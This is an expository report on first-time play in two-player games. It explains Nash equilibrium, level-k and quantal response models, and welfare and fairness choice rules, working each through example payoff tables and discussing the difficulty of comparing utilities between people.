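# Fairness and welfare rules in games: choosing by the gap between payoffs or by their sum

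## Games, payoffs and first-time play

A welfare rule and a fairness rule are two simple ways of choosing an action in a game, meaning any situation in which people's outcomes depend on other people's choices as well as their own. A player who follows the welfare rule finds the outcome with the largest total payoff and chooses an action that can lead to it. A player who follows the fairness rule does the same for the outcome with the smallest gap between the players' payoffs. Neither rule requires a player to guess what the other player will do.

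Researchers study these rules to learn whether people who cooperate or coordinate in a game they have never played are trying to increase their own payoff, increase the total, or make payoffs equal. A single choice seldom settles this, because the same action can serve all three aims. Telling them apart requires games with payoffs chosen so that the aims lead to different actions.

### Reading a payoff table

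The usual way to write down a small game is a table. One player (Row) picks a row, the other (Column) picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice first. Each cell is an outcome, meaning one combination of actions. The numbers in the cell are its payoff profile, with Row's payoff first and Column's second. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
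| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. So defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating, meaning it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Column.

A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does (or what the player believes the other will do). A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither player would gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. If both players cooperated instead, each would get 3 rather than 1. Economists call this a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

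The argument for defecting depends only on the order of the payoffs. The *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats them as a ranking, in which 5 is better than 3 by an unspecified amount. Calculating a total or a gap requires more than a ranking, because adding Row's payoff to Column's, or subtracting one from the other, assumes that both are on a common scale. Experimenters get a rough common scale by paying players in money, though a dollar may not matter equally to two people.

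The second game, Hi-Lo, has no conflict in it at all:

| | Column: High | Column: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost anyone can see that both players should choose High, but it is surprisingly hard to derive this from the definitions above. Both players choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low, because the best response to Low is Low. Moving from both Low to both High would be a Pareto improvement, but neither player can make that move alone.

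In the third game two people want to meet and have three places to choose from. Row likes A best, Column likes B best, and E is a compromise that suits them equally:

| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 7, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: B** | 0, 0 | 4, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: E** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Each of the three meetings is a Nash equilibrium and a Pareto improvement on failing to meet. None is a Pareto improvement on another, because moving from one meeting place to another always leaves at least one player worse off.

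### Why the first play is a separate subject

The first experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma studied repeated rather than first-time play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play the game one hundred times in succession. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) mentions a letter in which Nash later pointed out that the theory for a single play might not apply to a repeated game. A player who will meet the same partner again can reward or punish that partner, and can also learn what the partner tends to do.

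Learning alone can change behaviour a great deal. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, describe a contest in which everybody picks a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. Nobody should guess above 67, because the target cannot be higher than that. If nobody guesses above 67, nobody should guess above 45, and so on down to zero, which is the only equilibrium. Real groups typically average between 20 and 35 at first, but the average moves close to 0 when the same group plays several times. An experimenter who looked only at the later rounds would conclude that equilibrium theory works well here, and would learn almost nothing about how people play a game for the first time.

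Experimenters isolate the first approach by withholding feedback. In the largest recent study, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues recruited 4,900 people online and gave each of them 20 games from a pool of 2,416 games with two actions per player. Participants got a new partner after every game and were not told how earlier games had turned out. By the twentieth game, they had some practice at reading payoff tables but still had no evidence about what other people do.

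### How badly Nash equilibrium predicts it

Equilibrium assumes that players choose the best action given their beliefs and that their beliefs about one another are correct. Camerer and colleagues separate these two assumptions. The second is a strong one for players who have never seen the game played.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, pooled ten earlier data sets covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. In 82% of the games, at least one participant took an action to which every Nash equilibrium assigns probability zero, but one careless participant is enough for a game to count towards that figure. A fairer test is whether equilibrium predicts the most common choice. Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, ran this test on 86 symmetric games with three actions each. Random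 guessing predicts the most common action a third of the time. Choosing at random among the actions that belong to a Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomise predicted it 42% of the time.

Only part of that low score comes from games with several equilibria, where the Nash prediction is itself a guess. Wright and Leyton-Brown also gave equilibrium an unfair advantage by picking whichever equilibrium best fitted the test data and letting players choose at random some of the time. Even so, the equilibrium predictions were significantly worse than those of the best established behavioural model on six of the ten data sets. When they fitted the amount of random choice to the data, it made up well over half of the prediction.

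People play some games close to equilibrium at the first attempt. Camerer and colleagues cite one in which players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is very close to the number the market can hold. But Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, built a series of games that people played once, each with a version in which behaviour matched the equilibrium well, and for each game they found a change in the payoffs that produced a large mismatch.

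### Levels of reasoning

The main alternatives drop the assumption that beliefs are correct. In a *level-k* model, players differ in how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player does not think about the other player and is usually assumed to pick every action with equal probability. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1, and so on. In the number-guessing contest, level-0 players average 50, so level-1 players guess about 33 and level-2 players about 22, which is roughly what real groups guess.

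The *cognitive hierarchy* model of Camerer and colleagues changes one thing. A player at level k believes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels, in the right relative proportions. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, and the rest are higher. A level-2 player then thinks that 40% of opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, expects an average guess of 40, and guesses about 27.

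In these models, level-1 players choose High in Hi-Lo because it yields an average payoff of 1 against a random opponent, while Low yields 0.5. Players at every higher level also choose High. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every player from level 1 upwards defects because defection is dominant. The only cooperators are the half of level-0 players who choose cooperation by chance, which makes the cooperation rate 11% at τ = 1.5.

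The result is worse in the meeting game. A level-1 Row compares average payoffs of 7/3 for A, 4/3 for B and 5/3 for E, and goes to A. A level-1 Column goes to B by the same reasoning, so two level-1 players miss each other. Two level-2 players also miss each other, because each gives way: Row goes to B and Column goes to A. No player above level 0 goes to E. For Row, A always beats E, because Column is at least as likely to go to A as to E, and meeting at A gives Row a higher payoff. If many real people choose E, the compromise, neither model can explain it with a random level-0 and exact best responses.

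However, the models do well on games in general. The level-1 action was the most common choice in 72% of Fudenberg and Liang's 86 games, compared with 42% for the Nash equilibrium action. Zhu and colleagues scored models by "completeness", where 0% means no better than random prediction and 100% means as good as a neural network trained on the same choices. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, while level-1 reasoning with some noise and risk aversion added scored 82%.

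Fudenberg and Liang then used an algorithm to generate 200 games in which they expected the level-1 action (adjusted for risk aversion) to be unpopular, and had 40 people play each one. The adjusted level-1 model predicted play poorly in these games. A better predictor was whether an action belonged to a Nash equilibrium that was at least as good for both players as every other equilibrium, as both playing High is in Hi-Lo. So how well level-1 does across a large pool of games depends on which games are in the pool as well as on how people play.

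Researchers also disagree about τ, the average number of reasoning steps. Camerer and colleagues suggested τ = 1.5 as a reasonable guess for many games, and *General Social Agents* (2025) still uses it, with a random level-0, as a benchmark for 1,500 new games. Wright and Leyton-Brown's pooled data put τ between 0.70 and 0.76, about half that value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the lower value would raise accidental cooperation from 11% to about 24%, closer to what people do, because the model would assume that more players choose at random.

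### Noisy best responses

*Quantal response* relaxes the other assumption, that players always choose the best action given their beliefs. Better-paying actions become more likely without becoming certain, and expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the standard version, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = e^(λ·EU(a)) / Σ e^(λ·EU(b))

where EU(a) is the action's expected payoff, the sum runs over all the actions b that the player has, and λ (lambda) is the player's precision. With two actions this shrinks to

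P(first action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx))

where x is the expected payoff of the first action minus that of the second. At λ = 0 the player tosses a coin. As λ grows, the choice approaches an exact best response.

Suppose Row thinks Column is equally likely to cooperate or defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row's average payoff is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 from defecting and (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 from cooperating, so the difference is x = 1.5. With a low precision of λ = 0.2, Row defects with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57%. With λ = 2, the probability is 95%.

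The model awkwardly predicts that Row will cooperate more often when expecting Column to defect. Cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 2 if Row is sure that Column will cooperate, but by only 1 if Row is sure that Column will defect, and in the model players make a mistake more often when they lose less by it. At λ = 1, Row cooperates 27% of the time when sure of defection and 12% when sure of cooperation. Somebody who cooperates because they trust the other player would show the opposite pattern.

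Quantal response can be used alone or within a level-k or cognitive hierarchy model. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, used it alone and kept the assumption that beliefs are correct, so each player responds noisily to the other's actual noisy behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with λ = 1, each player cooperates about 23% of the time in equilibrium. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that models combining noise with limited steps of reasoning generally predicted better than models with only one of the two.

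The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. A λ of 1 for payoffs in dollars corresponds to 0.01 for the same payoffs in cents, so values from different experiments can be compared only when they are in the same units. No single value suits every game, either. When Zhu and colleagues let a neural network set the player's own noise, the beliefs about the other player's noise and the mix of reasoning levels separately for each game, completeness rose from 82% to 97%. Much of the gain came from varying the player's own noise, which was greater in games that were harder to work out.

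### The random player at the bottom

All the level models start from level-0. The data do not support the view, held by many researchers, that few or no real people play at this level and that it only describes a player whom others imagine. In the best of the established models that Wright and Leyton-Brown compared, which has three levels and noisy responses, they estimated that 32% of players were at level 0. Earlier estimates ranged from none to about 40%. A high estimate could mean that the model is wrong in some other respect, and that play it fails to explain is being counted as random level-0 play. But this model's noisy responses already allow for mistakes, and Wright and Leyton-Brown concluded that play without strategic reasoning is probably common.

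Camerer and colleagues called random choice by level-0 players "a placeholder assumption". Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) point out in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* that, in a game with two actions, this assumption gives a level-0 player an even chance of choosing an action that always leaves everyone with next to nothing. Hardly anyone would do that, or expect it of someone else. They replaced the random player with one who follows simple rules about payoffs, including the welfare and fairness rules.

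## Own-payoff rules, the welfare rule and the fairness rule defined

All the rules that Wright and Leyton-Brown tried in place of the random level-0 player work in two steps. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) describes these steps in general form. First, the player uses a formula called the *potential function* to turn the payoff profile of each outcome into one number. Then the player applies a *response rule* to the resulting table of numbers to pick an action or give each action a probability.

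In the first step, the player may use only the payoffs in a cell to work out that cell's number. In the second step, the player may use the finished table in any way, such as looking for the largest number or averaging each row.

The following game separates the rules from one another:

| | Column: L | Column: C | Column: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 9, 2 | 3, 6 | 4, 7 |
| **Row: M** | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 6, 3 |
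| **Row: D** | 1, 8 | 8, 5 | 0, 4 |

In every cell at least one player would gain by switching, so the game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. In its only equilibrium, Row plays U with probability 3/7 and D with 4/7, while Column plays L with probability 5/13 and C with 8/13. Few people would work that out at first sight, but they could apply the simple rules in about a minute with a pencil.

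### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

The simplest potential function keeps the player's own payoff and drops the other player's. Write u(a, b) for a player's own payoff when that player chooses a and the other player chooses b. For Row, the table of potentials is:

| | L | C | R | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 9 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| **M** | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **D** | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

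A *maxmax* player chooses the action with the best best case, which means the a that maximises

max_b u(a, b)

Row compares 9, 6 and 8, and picks U. A *maxmin* player chooses the action with the best worst case, the a that maximises

min_b u(a, b)

Row now compares 3, 2 and 0, and picks U again.

*Minimax regret* takes a little more work. Regret is the amount by which a player falls short of the best payoff that was available, given what the other player did:

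r(a, b) = max_a′ u(a′, b) − u(a, b)

If Column plays L, Row's best payoff is 9, so Row regrets nothing after U, 4 after M and 8 after D. Row does the same for the other two columns:

| | L | C | R | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| **M** | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **D** | 8 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

A minimax regret player chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is again U. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this criterion in 1951 for decisions in which nobody can put probabilities on what might happen. Minimax regret is easily confused with plain *minimax*, which means keeping the other player's best possible payoff as low as possible. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a minimax player has to know the opponent's payoffs, while a maxmin player needs to know only their own.

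A level-1 player also picks U here, because U's average payoff is 5.3, compared with 4.3 for M and 3 for D. So someone who sees Row choose U can't tell which of these four methods Row used.

The last own-payoff rule, *max symmetric*, applies only to symmetric games. A player assumes that the other player will choose the same action, and so chooses the action a that maximises u(a, a). In Hi-Lo, where both players get 2 for choosing High together and 1 for choosing Low together, the player therefore chooses High. A player needs only their own payoffs to apply the rule, but needs both players' payoffs to check that the game is symmetric.

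Max symmetric gives no recommendation in the three-by-three game because the game is not symmetric. In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) use a looser version, *max diagonal*, which applies to any game where both players have the same number of actions. Row would compare the diagonal payoffs, 9 for U, 2 for M and 0 for D, and pick U. But if the experimenter had printed column C before column L, the same game would have 3, 5 and 0 on its diagonal, and Row would pick M. Wright and Leyton-Brown used only rules whose recommendations don't depend on the order of the actions.

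### The welfare rule and the fairness rule

Now write v(a, b) for the other player's payoff. A *welfare* player chooses the a that maximises

max_b [u(a, b) + v(a, b)]

and a *fairness* player chooses the a that minimises

min_b |u(a, b) − v(a, b)|

Here are the sums:

| | L | C | R | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 11 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| **M** | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| **D** | 9 | 13 | 4 | 13 |

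And these are the gaps:

| | L | C | R | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **M** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **D** | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The largest sum of payoffs in the game is 13, at (D, C), so a welfare player in Row's position picks D. The smallest gap between payoffs is 0, at (M, L), so a fairness player picks M. The own-payoff rules lead to U, so the rules between them select all three of Row's actions.

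The vertical bars in the fairness formula mean that Row considers only the size of the gap between payoffs, not who is ahead. A Row who wanted the biggest possible lead would use the same subtraction without the bars and pick U, hoping to get 9 to Column's 2. That is almost the opposite of how the fairness rule would have Row behave. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss this concern with relative payoffs as one form that zero-sum thinking can take.

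For games with more than two players, Wright and Leyton-Brown define the welfare rule by the sum of all payoffs and the fairness rule by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. If three players get 2, 5 and 9, the sum is 16 and the gap is 7. The middle payoff does not affect the gap, which would still be 7 if the payoffs were 2, 2 and 9 or 2, 9 and 9. Other measures of inequality would distinguish these cases. All the games in their data had two players, so they could not check whether people judge fairness this way in larger groups.

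These rules have several names in the literature. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, call a maxmax player Optimistic, a maxmin player Pessimistic and a welfare player Altruistic. "Altruistic" is a slightly odd label, since a welfare player gives equal weight to their own payoff and the other player's. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, call the welfare rule "social maximum" and the fairness rule "equality".

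The welfare and fairness rules take more effort than maxmax or maxmin. In the game above, a maxmax player reads nine numbers and finds the largest, while a welfare player reads eighteen, adds them in nine pairs and then finds the largest sum. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig report a ranking of nine methods by the number of elementary mental operations required. Nash equilibrium requires the most, and maxmax, maxmin and level-1 require the fewest. The welfare and fairness rules fall in between, but they require more operations than level-2 or even level-3 reasoning. They are simple in the sense that a player doesn't have to predict what the opponent will do.

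### When both players follow the same rule

Column can apply each rule too. A maxmax Column compares best cases of 8 for L, 6 for C and 7 for R, and picks L. A maxmin Column compares worst cases of 2, 4 and 3, and picks C. Column's largest regrets are 5, 3 and 4, so a Column who minimizes the largest regret also picks C. The tables of sums and gaps are the same for both players, so a welfare Column picks C, which contains the largest sum, 13, and a fairness Column picks L, which contains the smallest gap, 0.

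| Rule that both follow | Row | Column | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | U | L | 9, 2 |
| Maxmin | U | C | 3, 6 |
| Minimax regret | U | C | 3, 6 |
| Welfare | D | C | 8, 5 |
| Fairness | M | L | 5, 5 |

Of the two maxmax players, Row aims for the 9 at U and L and Column aims for the 8 at D and L, and only Row succeeds. Two welfare players, however, compare the same sums, so if one outcome has a larger sum than all the others, both aim for it and are certain to reach it. Two fairness players are equally certain to reach an outcome whose gap is smaller than all the others. Costa-Gomes and colleagues make the related point in a footnote that an Altruistic player implicitly assumes the others are Altruistic too.

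The outcomes are poor when the assumption is wrong. If Row follows the welfare rule and Column the fairness rule, they play D and L and get 1 and 8. That is one of the two most unequal outcomes in the game, and its total is only 9. If they swap rules, they get 2 and 4, the second-lowest total in the table.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in some games two cautious maxmin players both earn more than they would in any Nash equilibrium. The result generally still holds when the payoffs change slightly. In the game above, maxmin gives Column 6 instead of an equilibrium average of 5.4, but it gives Row 3 instead of 5.3.

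### All-or-nothing and graded versions

So far each rule has either recommended an action or not, and a player picks at random among actions that tie. But two actions with nearly the same score are probably about equally tempting, so Wright and Leyton-Brown also define a graded version of each rule, in which every action keeps its score. For a welfare Row, each action's score is its largest sum, which is 11 for U, 10 for M and 13 for D.

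They turn scores into probabilities in one of two ways. The *linear* way divides each score by the total, which gives 32% for U, 29% for M and 38% for D, close to choosing at random. The *logit* way uses the quantal response formula with scores in place of expected payoffs. With a precision of 1, Row then chooses D 84% of the time, U 11% and M 4%. So two models that both include a "graded welfare rule" can make very different predictions from the same sums.

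A player wants to keep regrets and gaps small, so the modeller has to convert them into scores that are higher when the regret or gap is smaller. Wright and Leyton-Brown replace x by 1/x in the linear form and by −x in the logit form. In the linear form, Row's largest regrets of 5, 6 and 8 become 1/5, 1/6 and 1/8, which gives probabilities of 41% for U, 34% for M and 25% for D. This form causes a problem for the fairness rule, because 1/x is undefined when x is 0. A program that uses it needs a special convention for perfectly equal outcomes, which a fairness player likes best. The logit form does not have this problem and puts 91% on M.

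A modeller can also mix the rules. In the linear mixture, each rule has a weight, and random choice gets the remaining weight. An action's score is the random-choice weight plus the weights of all the rules that recommend it. Suppose fairness has a weight of 0.4, and welfare, maxmax and random choice have 0.2 each. Then M scores 0.6, while U and D score 0.4 each. After dividing by the total of 1.4, the model predicts M 43% of the time and each of the others 29%.

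When a model mixes several rules, a rule that recommends every action can weaken its predictions. In Hi-Lo all four outcomes have a gap of 0, so a fairness player has no reason to prefer either action. If fairness has a weight of 0.6, maxmax 0.3 and random choice 0.1, High scores 1.0 and Low scores 0.7, so the model predicts High only 59% of the time, even though maxmax, the only rule that separates the two actions, favours it. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore set a rule's score to zero in any game where it does not distinguish between the actions. High then scores 0.4 and Low 0.1, and the prediction rises to 80%.

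### What the two definitions leave out

A fairness player cares only about the gap between payoffs, so an outcome that pays both players 1 is as good as one that pays both 5. Suppose the payoffs at D and R were 1, 1 instead of 0, 4. The game would then have two outcomes with no gap, so a fairness Row would toss a coin between M and D, and a fairness Column would toss one between L and R. They would get unequal payoffs half the time and 1 each a quarter of the time. Even in the original game, two fairness players end up with 5, 5 when 8, 5 was available, so Row gets 3 points less and Column gains nothing.

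Because of this indifference, the fairness rule recommends every action in a symmetric game. Two players who choose the same action in such a game get the same payoff, so every action has at least one outcome with a gap of 0. The graded version can't distinguish between the actions either, since they all have the same smallest gap. Of the 142 games in the data that Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled, 91 are symmetric, so the fairness rule can favour one action over another in at most 51. Symmetric games therefore can't show whether people follow this rule, though they may show other things about people's taste for equality.

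The max symmetric rule partly addresses this shortcoming. A player who follows it considers only the outcomes in which both players choose the same action and so receive equal payoffs, and picks the action that gives the highest payoff among these.

A welfare player, by contrast, does not care who gets what. If the payoffs when Row plays D and Column plays C were 0, 13 instead of 8, 5, the sum would be the same and Row would still pick D, although Row could then never get more than 1 from it. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, give an example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 2 if they cooperate, but if Row defects while Column cooperates, Row gets 5 and Column gets 0. That outcome has the largest sum, 5 rather than 4, so anyone who maximises the sum prefers it. They object that this completely sacrifices Column's interests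 for Row's.

Both rules are also optimistic. A Row player who uses the welfare rule picks D because the payoffs sum to 13 if Column plays C, and ignores the fact that Row gets 1 or 0 if Column plays anything else. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig note that players who use these rules add or subtract the payoffs in each outcome and compare the results without weighting them by probability.

Suppose Column has a fourth action, X, that always gives Column 3. Row gets 20 for playing U against X and nothing for playing M or D. A selfish Column would never choose X, because C always gives Column more. But the payoffs at U and X sum to 23, so a Row that follows the welfare rule switches from D to U.

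The optimism comes from the response rule and not from the use of sums or gaps. A player could just as well judge each action by its worst cell or by the average of its row. In the original game that would lead Row to the following choices:

| What Row scores | By the best cell | By the worst cell | By the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | U | U | U |
| Sum of payoffs | D | U | U |
| Gap between payoffs | M | M | M |

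A Row who wants a large total but doubts that Column will play C should pick U, where the sum is never below 9. So a person who cares a lot about the total may still not choose as the welfare rule predicts. If the rule fails in some game, that is evidence against the combination of caring about sums and being optimistic, but not necessarily against the idea that people care about sums.

### Adding and subtracting the utilities of different people

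All these calculations treat a point for Row and a point for Column as the same thing, and many economists would object to that. In standard game theory a payoff is a utility, a number that represents how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Economists infer it from the gambles that the person would accept. Such numbers have no natural unit and no natural zero, rather like temperatures, which can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If u describes somebody's preferences, then so does

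u′ = k·u + c

for any positive k and any c. Karpus and Radzvilas argue that a change of this kind shouldn't affect which outcome is best for the players as a group, since the players still want exactly the same things.

The welfare rule does not pass this test. Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by 4 and leaving Column's unchanged raises the sum at D and C to 32 + 5 = 37 and the sum at U and L to 36 + 2 = 38, so Row switches from D to U. Row makes this switch for any multiplier greater than 3. Column, working from the same table, switches from C to L.

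The fairness rule doesn't pass it either. Suppose 7 is added to all of Column's payoffs and Row's stay the same. The outcome at M and L changes from 5, 5 to 5, 12, and the outcome at U and L changes from 9, 2 to 9, 9, so Row switches from M to U. Before the change, the outcome at U and L was one of the two most unequal in the game.

Maxmax, maxmin and minimax regret all still lead to U after either change, and the Nash equilibrium keeps the same probabilities. The rules are this robust only in their all-or-nothing versions. Under the linear graded version of maxmin, Row plays U, M and D with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%. Adding 10 to all of Row's payoffs changes these to 37%, 34% and 29%. Max symmetric stops applying when one player's payoffs are rescaled, because the payoffs of a symmetric game are then no longer symmetric.

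The welfare and fairness rules need different kinds of comparison between people. Adding 7 to Column's payoffs raises every sum by 7, so it does not change a welfare player's choice. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that adding up utilities requires comparing *differences*, such as whether Row gains more from a move than Column loses. This needs a common unit, but does not depend on where each person's zero is set. Deciding who is worse off requires comparing *levels*, so the zeros matter.

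A fairness player has to compare levels to recognise an outcome as equal, and also needs a common unit to rank a gap of 2 below a gap of 3. Harsanyi shows that anyone who can compare levels can also derive a common unit, at least for utilities that measure strength of preference. Suppose Row and Column are equally well off in one situation, and equally well off again in another that both prefer. Then Row's gain from moving to the second situation must be as large as Column's, and that gain can serve as the common unit. A common unit alone is not enough to compare levels, so the fairness rule rests on a stronger assumption than the welfare rule.

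One reply to the objection is that the rules can be about points or dollars instead of utility. An experimenter can test whether people choose the largest total of either without assuming that a dollar is worth as much to one person as to another. If each of Row's points were worth four times as much money as each of Column's, a player who adds up points would pick D and a player who adds up money would pick U, so an experiment could show which total people use.

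It is not always obvious which payments count. Costa-Gomes and colleagues had people play 18 games, then paid each participant 40 cents for every point earned in one game drawn at random. Each participant drew separately, so two people who had arranged equal payoffs in one game could still go home with very different amounts. Everyone also got $5 for turning up and passing a test on the instructions. If only the Column players had received this fee, worth 12.5 points, a fairness player would have had to decide whether to include it in the gap.

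Harsanyi answers the objection by arguing that people can compare utilities. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most is comparing different people's utilities, and nobody finds that question meaningless. He supposes that the same laws determine everyone's utility from their situation and psychological characteristics. If so, one person can estimate how well off another would be in a given situation. The estimate may be wrong, especially across cultures, but that does not make it meaningless. He thinks that critics such as the economist Lionel Robbins greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. He concedes that some cases are hard, such as judging whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

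Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparing utility between people, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If that increase counts the same for everyone, it provides the common unit that a welfare player needs, but it does not by itself provide the common zero that a fairness player needs.

Harsanyi's defence is of limited use to the players in most experiments, because they face an anonymous stranger and know nothing about that person's character or circumstances. The natural assumption is that the stranger is much like themselves, which leads them back to comparing the points in the table.

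Karpus and Radzvilas avoid comparing well-being altogether. They measure how far each player gets from a reference point towards the best payoff that this player could have had in the game:

advantage = (payoff − reference) / (best payoff − reference)

The *mutual advantage* of an outcome is the smaller of the two players' advantages. The best outcome for the players as a group is the one with the largest mutual advantage, provided that nobody gets less than they could have guaranteed themselves. The reference point can be a player's worst payoff in the game, the worst payoff that could result if both players reasoned by best responses, or the maxmin payoff. In the three-by-three game the first two coincide, at 0 for Row and 2 for Column. Four of the nine outcomes then look like this:

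| Outcome | Payoffs | Row's advantage | Column's advantage | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U and L | 9, 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| U and R | 4, 7 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| M and L | 5, 5 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D and C | 8, 5 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Multiplying Row's payoffs by 4 or adding 7 to Column's doesn't change any advantage, so the measure passes the test that the welfare and fairness rules fail. It still treats half of Row's range as equal to half of Column's, even if Row is playing for pennies and Column for a house. Karpus and Radzvilas accept this because they intend the measure for cases where nobody can tell whose stakes are higher. If people can tell, the players should rescale the advantages first.

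In this game, the measure does not rank the welfare player's favourite outcome above or below the fairness player's. The two tie at 0.50, and they also tie if the reference points are the maxmin payoffs of 3 and 4. Row's extra 3 points at D and C do not break the tie, because Column's advantage is the smaller one there. Random choice would break it. If Row plays D while Column plays L about 30% of the time and C otherwise, both players have an advantage of about 0.65.

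Action X would also break the tie, although Column has no selfish reason to use it. With a possible payoff of 20 in the table, Row's advantage falls to 0.25 at (M, L) and to 0.40 at (D, C), which makes (D, C) the best outcome even though the payoffs in those two cells are unchanged. A player who uses this measure needs the whole table to score one outcome, whereas a sum or a gap depends only on the payoffs in its own cell.

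## How a rule of choice differs from a social preference

Row may play D in the three-by-three game because Row follows the welfare rule, or because Row wants the total to be large and thinks Column will probably play C. In the second case, economists would say that Row has a *social preference*, a utility function that includes other people's payoffs as well as Row's own. Row turns each outcome into a number in both cases, but only a Row with a social preference then picks the best action given beliefs about what Column will do.

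An experimenter could distinguish the welfare rule from a preference for a large total by changing what Row expects and leaving the payoffs alone. The payoff sums are 11, 9 and 11 for U and 9, 13 and 4 for D. Suppose Row learns that 80% of earlier Column players chose L and 20% chose C. The average total is then 10.6 for U and 9.8 for D, so a Row who wants a large total switches to U. A Row who follows the welfare rule stays with D.

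### Given and effective payoffs

Psychologists studied social preferences well before economists did. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock proposed that people in experimental games may seek their own gain, the joint gain or a lead over the other player. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut built this idea into interdependence theory, a general account of how people depend on one another. In a 1978 book they distinguished the *given matrix*, the payoffs that the situation offers, from the *effective matrix*, the payoffs that people act on after taking their wider concerns into account.

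In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report, Row's effective payoffs would be:

| What Row cares about | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Row defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum of payoffs | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Lead over Column | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Small gap | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Whatever Column does, a Row who cares about the sum does better by cooperating, and a Row who cares about their lead over Column does better by defecting. A Row who cares only about keeping the gap small wants to do the same as Column, so has to guess what Column will do. The fairness rule favours neither action, as in every symmetric game.

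Researchers at first tended to treat joint gain and equality as one "prosocial" motive. Paul Van Lange separated them in a 1999 model in which a person gives separate weights to their own payoff, the other person's payoff and equality. In this model, prosocial people give positive weight to both the other person's payoff and equality. The two motives often occur together, but they conflict in any game where the outcome with the largest total is unequal.

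### Measuring the preference without the beliefs

A person's choice in a game depends on both what they want and what they expect the other player to do, so Messick and McClintock removed the other player's choice. In their *decomposed game*, which economists usually call a dictator game, one person alone decides how much each of two people gets. For example, one option might give the decider $100 and a stranger $10, while the other gives each of them $85. Someone who chooses $85 for each must care about something besides their own payoff, because beliefs about the stranger's behaviour can't explain the choice.

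Psychologists call the preference that such choices reveal a person's *social value orientation*. One common test has nine questions with three options each, and sorts people by the kind of option they pick at least six times. In studies of adults, up to 60% are classified as prosocial, 30–40% as individualistic and 5–10% as competitive.

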